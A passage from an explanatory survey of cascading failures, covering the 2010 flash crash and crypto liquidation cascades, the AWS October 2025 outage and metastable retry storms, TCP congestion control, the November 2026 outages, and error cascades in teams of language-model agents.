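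The same trading strategy can do more damage in a fragile market. High-frequency traders specialised in taking the last contracts available at a price just before it moved. They normally accounted for about 34% of the selling that accepted an existing buy order, but their share was 55% in the last 100 contracts before a price fell and 15% in the first 100 at the new price. On a normal day, this strategy costs slower traders a little money. When few buy orders are left, it can use them up sooner.

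Kirilenko and colleagues describe the role of high-frequency traders differently in successive versions of their paper. In the 2011 draft, they conclude that the traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile by how they responded. In the 2014 draft, they say that the traders contributed by demanding to trade ahead of others. In the published abstract, they report only that the traders' trading pattern did not change. They warn that their regressions cannot establish causes because prices and holdings affect each other. The evidence fits better with the view that high-frequency traders enlarged the fall than with the view that they started it.

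### The dispute over the large order, and spoofing

News reports identified the seller as the fund company Waddell & Reed. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said its sale was only about 1% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day, and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily.

Daily volume is a poor comparison for the program's sales, because it counts the same contract again each time short-term traders resell it. During the fall, investors sold 34,000 more contracts than they bought, which roughly matches the 35,000 the program sold. Without the program, their buying and selling would have nearly balanced if nothing else had changed.

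The market data company Nanex argued that the program only waited for buyers and never submitted orders that would execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose study Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. But the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell at the pause, and it sold them while prices were recovering. The order alone therefore cannot explain the crash, and the number of buy orders waiting when it arrived also mattered. Another study that Kirilenko and colleagues cite found abnormal order flow in the hours before the fall, which suggests that the market was already under strain.

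Spoofing may have added to that strain. A spoofer places large orders and cancels them before they execute, which gives other traders a false impression of supply or demand. A US court later convicted Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had used an automated program to do this before the crash. According to News Anyway's *When Algorithms Collide* (2026), investigators never established whether the spoofing caused the crash or only worsened the conditions for it. The account-level study cannot settle this because its data exclude unexecuted orders.

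### Are markets near a critical point?

Some physicists see the flash crash as an example of a more general fragility. In *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, Bouchaud (2024) argues that competition among market makers may bring markets close to a critical point, like that of the sandpile. Market makers earn the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices, and lose money when better-informed traders take advantage of their offers. In his account, competition narrows the spread until market makers barely break even. Any rise in volatility then threatens them with losses, so they widen the spread or offer to trade less. Each trade then moves the price further, which raises volatility again.

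Part of Bouchaud's evidence is that most large price jumps have no obvious cause in the news. Models fitted to market data also give a high feedback parameter g, which measures how strongly past volatility or trading activity feeds into future volatility or activity. Average squared volatility equals its level without feedback divided by 1 - g. Estimates of g are about 0.8 or more, so feedback would multiply average squared volatility by about five or more.

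A value of 0.8 is still below the critical value of 1, and in a branching process λ = 0.8 would cut off the power law at about 40 failures. Daily price changes have a power-law tail, but the density exponent α is between 4 and 6, compared with 3/2 for cascade sizes in a critical branching process. A price change ten times larger is thus 1,000 to 100,000 times rarer. The two exponents need not match, since a price change is not a count of failures, but the tail is not direct evidence of criticality.

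A rival theory attributes large price changes to large investors, whose sizes are heavy-tailed, much as the city-size theory explains blackouts. Bouchaud objects that large investors split their orders into small pieces, and that big price changes coincide with shortages of buy or sell orders rather than with unusually large trades. The flash crash partly fits both theories, because buy orders nearly ran out but the sale was also the largest change in any trader's daily E-mini position that year. The crash is therefore a weak example of a small disturbance with an enormous effect. Bouchaud acknowledges that several mechanisms could bring markets near a critical point and that none has gained acceptance by making clear, testable predictions.

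### Automated liquidations in October 2025

On 10 October 2025, the US announced 100% tariffs on Chinese imports, setting off the largest recorded cascade of forced sales in cryptocurrency futures. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts within a few hours, as Garcia Seuma reports in *Where does the criticality live?* (2026).

The positions were perpetual futures, contracts with no end date that traders can hold with a small deposit. Someone who deposits $1,000 for a $10,000 position loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10%. The exchange's software therefore sells the position before the deposit runs out, whatever the price. The sale pushes the price down, which can trigger forced sales in other accounts.

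Garcia Seuma's *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) measures λ for this process. It multiplies the price fall caused by each dollar of forced selling by the forced selling that a given price fall triggers. For example, if $100 million of forced sales lowers the price by 1%, and a 1% fall forces another $15 million of sales, λ is 0.15. The exchange Hyperliquid publishes every forced trade, and in that record λ stayed at about 0.1 to 0.2 throughout the crash. Each dollar of initial forced selling therefore led to only about 11 to 25 cents of further forced selling.

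The cascade was large mainly because the initial shock was large and crossed many accounts' thresholds. In that respect it resembles a common-cause failure. About 88% of the forced selling after the start of the crash came within 30 minutes.

This is evidence against a critical point, but it covers only one exchange and one kind of feedback, forced sales, and leaves out people who sold by choice. The price impact of each dollar sold also rose in all seven crypto crashes that Garcia Seuma studied, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.5 on the exchange Binance, as the liquidity loop in Bouchaud's account would predict. A low λ for forced sales and a high g for the whole market could both be correct.

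Another test is to look for early warnings of a critical point. Near such a point, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so successive deviations should become more alike. Garcia Seuma found this sign in prices before five of the seven crashes, but not before the two that followed sudden tariff news, including the October 2025 crash. No variable showed it before all seven. Order flow became less variable before all six crashes with order-flow data, but the change was too weak to warn of any single crash.

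Hyperliquid's controls probably helped keep λ low. Its backstop took more than 63% of the forced selling without sending it to the open market. When such measures are not enough, an exchange can use auto-deleveraging, which closes profitable traders' positions to cancel out those of insolvent ones. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts $2.05 billion of these closures on Hyperliquid that day, including a burst within five minutes. This contains the cascade by moving the cost to other traders. A trader who bet on a fall to protect other holdings could lose that protection in the middle of a crash. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) notes that little formal research exists on how robust these exchanges are when traders borrow heavily.

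### Pauses, price bands and kill switches

Each control on automated trading responds to a different part of the market:

| Control | What it observes | Who triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | One firm's orders, holdings and losses | The firm | Cancels its orders and stops its trading |
| Credit limit | The size or risk of a customer's orders | The clearing firm that guarantees the trades | Rejects the order |
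| Price band on futures orders | The price of each new order compared with the market | The exchange's software | Rejects orders far from the current price |
| Futures pause | Fast price movements in one contract | The exchange's software | Stops trades for a few seconds |
| Price band for a single share | The share's average price over the past five minutes | A data system shared by all US exchanges | Blocks trades outside the band, and leads to a five-minute pause if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds |

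A kill switch, which is a decentralised control, would probably have helped little on 6 May. It protects against a program that malfunctions or exceeds its firm's limits, but the sell program was doing what its owner wanted. If many firms had stopped trading at once, even fewer buy orders would have remained.

The CME pause stopped all trading in the E-mini market, though traders could still submit, change or cancel orders. It triggered when stop-loss orders would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, or roughly half a percent. An auction then set the new opening price. The pause interrupted the loop between falling prices and further sales, and gave buyers time to return. Prices began to recover immediately afterwards, which suggests that the pause helped, but this is a single case and buyers may have been about to return anyway. The exchange has since added pauses based on speed,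 and CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a trigger that responds when a price moves too many steps within a set time.

Pausing trading on only one of several exchanges can make a crash worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble and Accenture while other exchanges stayed open. According to CME Group, orders went to those other exchanges, which may have had fewer buyers, and the shares kept falling while the E-mini rose. The price bands that US regulators introduced after the crash therefore apply to a share on every exchange.

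Limits can also draw prices towards them, because traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated as they approached the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Both times the first halt took effect, prices reached the second limit within minutes of reopening, and regulators suspended the rule in its first week. Prices might have fallen that far without it, since investors were already worried about China's economy. But traders have much more reason to rush when the market might close for the day than when it might pause for five seconds.

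## Automated cloud services and the AWS outage of October 2025

A cloud service rarely gets a break in which to recover, as a market does when a pause in trading gives buyers time to return. Its customers' programs keep sending requests and automatically repeat the ones that fail. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, storage and databases over the internet. On 19 and 20 October 2025, its services in Northern Virginia had an outage that lasted more than 14 hours, although engineers repaired the original fault in under three. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* is the main account and gives all times in Pacific time.

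### How an address record became empty

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use to keep track of their work. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can take the request. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which have to change whenever a machine fails or AWS adds capacity, so software maintains them.

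One program, the DNS Planner, regularly produces a plan that lists the machines each name should point to. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run in separate groups of data centres and work independently, so that a local failure cannot stop the updates. Before a copy starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. On the night of 19 October, two of the copies interfered with each other:

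1. Enactor A passed its check and began to apply a plan, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. Enactor B, having finished, deleted all plans much older than its own, including the one that A had just applied.

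Deleting the plan removed every address from the record at 11:48 pm. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

Each copy followed its rules. Running three copies in separate locations protected AWS against the loss of one, but all three wrote to the same record, so a mistake by one could still affect everybody. Repeating the check at the moment of each change would have prevented this particular sequence of events.

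### Why the server-management system stayed overloaded

Engineers traced the fault to DNS by 12:38 am and restored the record at 2:25 am. Customers could reach DynamoDB again within 15 minutes but still could not start new virtual servers on EC2, AWS's server rental service.

A system called DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) manages EC2's physical machines. DWFM holds a lease on each machine, a temporary claim that it renews every few minutes by checking the machine's state. The check depends on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual servers already running stayed up, but EC2 could not place new ones on a machine without a lease.

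At 2:25 DWFM began to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before DWFM could complete them, and each failed attempt went back into the queue. DWFM was now doing work that it would have to repeat, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 they limited incoming requests and began restarting selected DWFM machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every physical machine had a lease again.

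The recovery then overloaded other systems:

| System | Problem | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Network Manager, which connects new virtual servers to the network | A backlog of settings built up while DWFM was stuck, and delays began at 6:21 am | Engineers reduced the load, and delays were back to normal by 10:36 |
| Network Load Balancer, which spreads requests over many servers | Health checks failed on new servers that had no network connection yet, then passed, then failed again | Engineers turned off automatic removal of capacity at 9:36 |
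| Lambda, which runs short programs on demand | Failed health checks led to the shutdown of some of its servers, and EC2 could not replace them | Lambda delayed background jobs until it had enough capacity at 11:27 |

The load balancer also had a feedback loop. The alternating health check results put more load on the system that ran the checks. This delayed the checks, and the delays caused automatic software to take working capacity out of service. Customers' connections failed where the remaining capacity was too small.

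The virtual servers that kept running did so because losing DynamoDB stopped only changes to them. This kind of protection also helps when power and communication networks depend on each other. The AWS support console could bypass an account-data system that failed to respond, but during the outage that system returned invalid responses instead, and the console locked out legitimate users.

### Metastable failure

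DWFM's collapse fits a pattern that Bronson and colleagues named metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A system with little spare capacity works well until a trigger, such as a burst of requests, overloads it. The overload then creates extra work, which keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. "Metastable" here describes the overloaded state, whereas in the traffic experiment on a circular track it described the smooth flow that could suddenly break down.

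Extra work usually comes from repeated requests, and engineers call the result a retry storm. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per time step while customers send 30. A customer's program resends its request every four steps until it gets an answer.

Suppose a step is one second and the server takes messages in order, without distinguishing repeats from new requests. The wait is then the number of messages in the queue divided by 35. A short surge in demand can leave queues of different lengths behind:

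| Messages in the queue | Wait for a new request | Times each request goes out | Messages arriving per second | Change in the queue per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 seconds | 1 | 30 | -5 |
| 200 | 5.7 seconds | 2 | 60 | +25 |
| 300 | 8.6 seconds | 3 | 90 | +55 |

A queue of 100 messages clears in 20 seconds, but a queue of 200 keeps growing even after customer demand returns to its level before the surge. The threshold is about 140 messages, which take the server four seconds to handle. Above it, the server works at full speed but spends half its time on duplicates, so it answers only about 17 different requests a second. Once each request is sent three times, the queue shrinks only if demand falls below about 12 requests a second.

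A model in Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues' *Modeling Metastability* (2025) has an even sharper threshold. Its server handles three requests per round, and when more than four are waiting, up to three repeats arrive each round. Under the model's equations, a burst of nine requests drains away. After a burst of ten, the queue settles at seven permanently, even if nobody sends a new request, because each round the server answers three requests and three repeats arrive. The paper proves that a metastable state requires a feedback loop, but a loop alone doesn't guarantee one. An ordinary queue has a loop, since waiting requests carry over to the next round, but it still empties.

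In the 2026 paper, Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that overload is a symptom of combining parts that each recover well alone but disturb one another. For example, it is sensible for a customer to repeat a lost request and for a server to work through its queue, but together these can keep the service overloaded. Such combinations can also cause other symptoms, as on a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

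For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common these failures are. They found 21 probable cases, including at least four of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of them, and outages of four to ten hours were the most common. Companies usually publish reports only on serious incidents, and some of the reports were vague, so these figures are a poor guide to how often small overloads turn into long ones.

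Operators often accept the risk because it saves money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache then fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle. This resembles highly optimised tolerance more than a sandpile, because the weakness comes from a design that suits the expected conditions.

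The AWS engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the idea of metastable failure but thought Bronson and colleagues had overstated its novelty. He pointed out that control engineers and researchers in health care and operations research knew such problems well. Internet engineers had also dealt with one in the 1980s.

### How senders ended congestion collapse on the internet

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. It was the first of a series of congestion collapses on the internet. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) traced them largely to the way computers retransmitted data.

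The internet carries data in packets, and the receiver acknowledges each one. A sender that gets no acknowledgement in time assumes the packet is lost and sends it again. On a busy network, many packets were late rather than lost, so senders added duplicates when the network had no room for them. In one recorded transfer, the sender repeated almost everything at least once and some data five times, and only 35% of the available capacity carried useful data.

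Jacobson and Mike Karels changed the software on the sending computers. Their main rules were:

- Start with one packet in transit and allow one more for every acknowledgement. This "slow start" doubles the number of packets in transit with each round trip.
- When a packet is lost, halve the number allowed in transit.
- While nothing is lost, raise that number by about one per round trip.
- Set the waiting time according to how much round-trip times vary, and lengthen it exponentially if the same packet has to go out repeatedly (exponential backoff).

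A sender with 16 packets in transit that loses one drops to eight, then needs about eight round trips to get back to 16. The rules cut the number sharply and raise it gradually because a network fills up quickly but takes a long time to drain.

Jacobson justified the halving with the equation L_i = N + γL_(i-1), where L_i is the network's load in one period, N is the load from new traffic, and γ is the fraction of the previous period's load that carries over, including repeats. If γ is below 1, the load settles at N/(1-γ), which has the same form as the mean cascade size in a branching process. If γ is above 1, queues grow exponentially, and senders can stop this only by reducing their traffic at least as fast as the queues grow.

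This control is decentralised. Each sender responds to its own acknowledgements and treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion, which every network already provides. When the transfer was repeated with slow start, the sender sent no unnecessary duplicates, and the rate of useful data transfer rose from 7 to 16 kilobytes per second.

Jacobson's paper includes only a few recorded transfers and reports from early users, but decades of use provide stronger evidence. ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* reports that slow start was still preventing congestion more than 30 years later, on a network with over 3.5 billion users. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* explains that some newer methods also respond to rising delay, which gives a warning before packets are lost.

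The method depends on cooperation, since a sender that ignores losses can take capacity from those that slow down. It also assumes that packets are rarely lost for reasons other than congestion. Jacobson estimated that damage causes the loss of under 1% of packets on most network paths.

### Backoff, retry budgets and load shedding

A computer sending a large file can slow down its new data as well as its repeats. But if a million customers each send one request to a cloud service, making them wait longer before retrying does not reduce the number of new requests. Jacobson acknowledged a related limit, that in theory even exponential backoff cannot guarantee stability if the number of users is infinite.

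Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that exponential backoff eliminates the failure in their simulation. In the simpler calculation above, backoff would not prevent the failure if the first repeat still went out after four seconds, because even one repeat per request would send 60 messages a second to a server that can handle 35.

Backoff works better with random waiting times. If thousands of programs lose a service at the same moment and all wait exactly one second, then two, then four, they all retry at the same moment each time. Random waits spread the retries out, although the total number stays the same.

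A retry budget limits the total number of retries by having each program count its own requests and repeat at most a fixed share of them, such as 10%. In the example, the server then gets at most 33 messages a second, so a queue of any length shrinks by at least two messages a second. The drawback is that some requests fail that would have succeeded on another attempt.

The server can also put new requests ahead of repeats. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer this to backoff because it adds no waiting time. The 30 new requests a second always fit within the server's capacity of 35, which leaves room for five repeats. This works only if programs label repeats as repeats.

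With load shedding, a server rejects requests that it could not answer in time. If the server in the example capped its queue at 100 messages, no accepted request would wait more than 2.9 seconds. But programs whose requests are rejected may try again immediately, so load shedding works best with a retry budget. Engineers used some form of load shedding in more than 55% of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied. AWS shed load in October 2025, when many customers who tried to start a server got the error "request limit exceeded".

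AWS plans to make some of these responses automatic. The systems that pass on network settings will limit incoming work based on queue length, and AWS will limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. AWS is also building tests of DWFM's recovery, which are useful because a system that runs well every day may never have had to renew all its leases at once. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mathematical models of queues with simulators to predict when a service is vulnerable.

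### Isolation in cells

A provider can also limit a failure by dividing a service into cells, separate copies that each serve some of the customers. With 20 equal cells, an overload in one should affect 5% of customers. This is similar to splitting a power grid into islands and has a similar drawback, because spare capacity in one cell cannot help another.

Shared dependencies weaken this protection. On 30 July 2024, one internal cell of Kinesis, AWS's data-streaming service, stopped working properly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia*, this caused errors and delays in at least seven other services for almost seven hours. During the October 2025 outage, some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not log in anywhere in the world because its software looked up user groups in Northern Virginia.

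Cells also lose their independence if software moves traffic between them when one fails. Moving traffic helps after a small failure but can spread a large one, as Microsoft found on 12 November 2026.

### The US outages of November 2026

Microsoft's outage disrupted email, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services. It started with the gateway servers that pass users' traffic to those services. Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden defect that made the servers unresponsive under heavy load. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, the defect came from a fix that had been in use for more than three months. Load tests had missed it because they concentrated on older machines with fewer processor cores.

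On 12 November the gateways were carrying extra traffic from Teams, about 14% of their capacity was out of service, and North American traffic was at its peak. Once servers began to fail, software steered users to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. More than 80% became unresponsive in under two hours. If total traffic had stayed the same, the remaining fifth would have received five times their usual traffic. Microsoft had divided the gateways into thousands of isolated units, but the isolation failed for a separate reason, which the company did not initially describe.

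This outage was a cascade of shifted load, much like one on a power grid. As in a metastable failure, waiting traffic also swamped servers as soon as they came back. But the defect was still in place, so the outage did not outlast its cause the way DWFM's collapse did. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that each server needed two restarts, one before the repair and one after. Microsoft now plans smaller failure zones and changes to how it redistributes traffic, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook*.

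A day later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped most departures in the United States for almost five hours. The problem began while the contractor L3Harris was installing a network device in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, testified that a technician had forced the installation through without knowing that a fibre-optic line was faulty (FedScoop, *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). The device then flooded the network with signals over a backup copper line.

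Older equipment became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of 22 regional control centres. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that L3Harris steadied the network by blocking two sites. AT&T's engineers had also ended their 1990 outage by cutting signalling traffic.

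The cause is still in dispute. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reports that L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the device's maker says it worked as configured. On 2 December the transport secretary asked for an independent investigation, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*.

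Five more organisations had outages by the following Tuesday. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* collected the explanations:

| Date | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Hidden defect in gateway servers, exposed by heavy load |
| 13 November | FAA | Faulty installation or incompatible devices (disputed) |
| 16 November | United Airlines | System outage, with no further cause given |
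| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Unspecified technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Problem during scheduled maintenance |

The government said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that anyone had attacked the systems. In the Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'*, however, T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, calls pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspects a shared supplier, update or dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford University considers a common agent very unlikely but does not rule one out.

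The probability of seven outages in six days depends on how often such outages normally happen, and Marlin gives no figure. If they occur independently and average one a week, the chance that at least one week in a year has seven or more is about 0.4%. The chance rises to about 21% if the average is two a week, and about 83% if it is three. News coverage also makes clusters look larger, because a sign-in problem at Marriott would probably have attracted little attention in a quieter week.

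A cluster of failures too large to be chance could still have a common cause, as the robotaxi failures in Wuhan probably did, rather than being a cascade. To show a cascade, investigators would have to find that one failure led to the next, for example that an airline's system stopped because it relied on a Microsoft service that had failed. Nobody has reported such a link between any of the seven organisations.

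Pressure to install security updates quickly may have contributed to the outages. AI tools had recently found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the NSA outage to the updates that followed. Senator Mark Warner argued that organisations now have to repair many systems at once. This explanation does not fit the two largest outages well, because Microsoft began installing its faulty fix in July and the FAA's contractor was replacing an old copper connection.

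## Teams of language-model agents working on shared tasks

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web or editing a file, and uses the results to choose the next ones. In a team, several agents divide up a task and read one another's messages, so one agent's mistake can spread to the others' work. A faulty message looks like any other text, and the agent that reads it may reject it, correct it or build on it.

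### How to count a cascade of reasoning

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, by Kavana Venkatesh and Jiaming Cui (April 2026), reported power laws in the work of teams of language-model agents. Venkatesh and Cui ran teams of 8 to 512 agents about 98,000 times on question-answering, reasoning, coding and planning tasks. They arranged the agents in seven topologies, including a chain, a star with one central agent, and a mesh. The agents in the main experiments all used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and each run had 20 steps.

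The paper calls each intermediate output a claim. An agent can revise a claim, contradict it, merge several claims into one, or delegate part of the task. A cascade is everything that traces back to one original claim, as in this example from the paper:

| Claim | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes a line of reasoning |
| 2 | Revises claim 1 to fit the constraints of the task |
| 3 | Contradicts claim 1 with an alternative |
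| 4 | Revises claim 2 |
| 5 | Merges claims 2, 3 and 4 |

Venkatesh and Cui call the size of a cascade its total cognitive effort, which is five in this example. They also measure parts of a cascade separately. Here, the chain of revisions is three claims long (1, 2 and 4), and the merge combines three claims. They say they analysed more than 1.5 million interactions, though the counts in two of their tables total about 1.32 million and 1.63 million.

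### The reported power laws

Total effort followed a truncated power law with α = 2.22 for cascades of eight or more events. The largest cascade had 1,320 events. The exponents for individual event types ranged from 2.16 for contradictions to 2.71 for merges. In every case, a truncated power law fitted better than a pure power law or a log-normal.

Venkatesh and Cui attribute the heavy tail to agents' tendency to work on claims that already have a lot of activity. In their model, the chance of choosing a claim with activity x is proportional to x^β. They estimate β at 0.16, which is a weak preference, since a claim with 100 times as much activity as another is only about twice as likely to be chosen. In teams of 512, the busiest 10% of agents did 29% of the work.

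The size of the largest cascade grew as N^0.85, where N is the number of agents, close to the exponent of 0.82 that the extreme-value rule predicts for α = 2.22. At the measured rate, the largest cascade in a team of 512 is about 34 times as big as in a team of 8.

The paper puts the cutoff of the power law for total effort at 57, so it covers only sizes from 8 to about 57. That cutoff is hard to reconcile with the largest cascade, which had 1,320 events. With a cutoff of 57, the largest of the 123,400 cascades in the tail should have had roughly 300 events, and the chance of one with 1,320 would be around one in a billion. The mismatch may come from fitting one curve to teams of very different sizes, since bigger teams can have bigger cascades.

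The agreement between 0.85 and 0.82 is also weaker evidence than it seems. The rule applies to a power law without a cutoff, and with a fixed cutoff the largest cascade would grow much more slowly. Bigger teams also got more tasks. A language model generated extra tasks for the study, with dependencies between them, and by the paper's formula a team of 8 got 5 tasks and a team of 512 got 105. If each agent acts once per step, a team of 8 can take only 160 actions in a run, so it could not have had a cascade of 1,320.

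Venkatesh and Cui say that α stays between 2 and 3 across tasks and topologies, but 5 of the 64 exponents in their breakdown fall outside that range. The lowest is 1.82, for contradictions in planning tasks on a mesh, and the highest is 3.07, for merges in question answering on a chain.

In the breakdown, moving from a chain to a mesh lowers α by exactly 0.30 in all 16 combinations of task and event type, and moving from a chain to a star lowers it by exactly 0.16. Separate fits to noisy data should not agree to two decimal places, especially when the margin of error is at least 0.04 even for the pooled data. The values look more like the output of a formula than 64 independent measurements, so they are weak evidence that the same pattern holds in each setting.

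A power law here would not show that the teams are near a critical point either. In the paper's theory, each claim leads to about one more on average (λ ≈ 1), but the paper reports no measurement of λ. A critical branching process would give an exponent of α = 3/2.

The size of a blackout measures damage, but the size of a reasoning cascade measures work, some of which is useful, so a large cascade is not in itself a failure. Venkatesh and Cui consider large cascades essential for exploring complex problems.

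### Too little merging

The finding about merging is more relevant to failure. The ratio of merges to events that expand a cascade was 0.21 for short cascades in small teams, but only 0.07 for the largest 1% of cascades in teams of 512. In these large cascades, agents kept delegating work and contradicting each other but rarely merged the results. Among the runs with the most activity, 68% failed, compared with 52% of all runs.

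This does not show that poor merging caused the failures, since a hard task could lead to both more activity and more failures. Each agent also had a context window of only 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text), so it could read only a few branches at once. Models with longer context windows might merge better.

To test the cause, Venkatesh and Cui added a rule that triggers merging. After t events in a cascade, the rule calculates

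a × t^b - M

where M is the number of merges so far, and the first term estimates the pressure from contradictions. The constants a and b come from earlier runs without the rule. If the result exceeds a threshold, an agent merges the latest outputs from all the branches into one claim, the other agents in the cascade receive it, and the count starts again. The threshold is one standard deviation above the average result at the end of cascades in those earlier runs. This is a form of negative feedback, because a cascade that keeps expanding without merging eventually sets off a merge.

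Success rates rose in every combination of task and topology. Relative to the rate without the rule, the gain ranged from 2.07% for question answering on a chain to 12.34% for planning on a mesh. Planning runs succeeded about 45% of the time on average, and a gain of 12.34% would raise that to about 51%. These results suggest that more merging helps, but they don't show how much the timing matters, because the comparison teams had no extra merges.

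### Tests for a critical point

Tests on single agents gave less support for criticality. The conference paper *World Model Science* (Song and Cai, 2027; online by September 2026) reports 22 experiments on agents working alone on long tasks. At each step, Song and Cai compare the state of the task implied by the agent's messages and actions with the correct state. An "error avalanche" is an unbroken series of steps in which the difference stays above a threshold, and its size is the sum of those differences. These avalanches spread over time within one agent's work, not from agent to agent.

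Errors did propagate in a puzzle where later steps depend on earlier ones. The average gap between paired runs was 0.12 at a dependency depth of one and about 1.9 at every greater depth tested. Agents also kept taking valid actions after they had lost track of the overall task. Checking only whether each action is allowed would miss such errors.

The evidence for a critical point was weaker:

- On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, a log-normal and a truncated power law both fitted avalanche sizes better than a pure power law.
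- A simple model in which an agent that is wrong tends to stay wrong explained part of the clustering of errors.
- The largest avalanche grew from 7 to 490 as the puzzle got longer, but a longer task also leaves more room for an unbroken series of errors.

Stress predicted collapse well only when the researchers added it themselves. When a puzzle run that collapsed was paired with one that didn't, the collapsed run had the higher stress score in about 98% of such pairs. For stress that arose naturally in the shop tasks, the corresponding figure for later errors was 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Task difficulty predicted these errors about as well.

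Song and Cai conclude that their evidence does not support a universal or sharply defined critical regime. They are less cautious in their abstract, where they say that they observed power-law behaviour.

Groups of agents can have a different kind of critical point, which separates a correct consensus from a wrong one. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, tried to predict this point for groups of 32 agents that judge whether a claim is true. Measurements on single agents implied that a group could not settle on the wrong answer if its members read messages from fewer than 6.4 of the 31 others on average. The prediction failed when tested in 1,414 runs. Even when 75% of the agents started with the correct answer, the correct side won only 28% to 45% of the time. The wording of the claims had biased agents towards an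 answer before they read any messages. Once Fukushima measured this bias separately for each claim, the same calculation reproduced the results and correctly predicted the transition points for a second model.

### How the structure of a team affects errors

A team's arrangement determines whether anyone checks an agent's work before others use it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The 2026 revision covers 260 configurations across six benchmarks and nine models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The teams usually had three working agents and the same total computing budget as the single agent.

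| Arrangement | How it works | Tasks solved | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and their answers are joined without checking | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| "Decentralised" | Agents debate with one another for three rounds | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs the agents, who also exchange some messages | 45.2% | 5.1 |
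| Centralised | A coordinator divides up the task and checks the results | 46.3% | 4.4 |

The teams that Kim and colleagues call "decentralised" use distributed control in the usual engineering sense, because their agents exchange messages. The independent teams in the same study are closer to what engineers call decentralised control.

Kim and colleagues measure error amplification in two ways. The first, task-level amplification, is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. A single agent failed 53.4% of tasks and independent teams failed 63.0%, which gives a ratio of 1.18. They report values of about 1.1 to 1.3, but the success rates in the table give 0.98 for debating teams and 1.01 for centralised ones, so on average those teams failed about as often as a single agent.

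Trace-level amplification estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in a run's record. A factor of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible when a single agent already fails more than half of the tasks.

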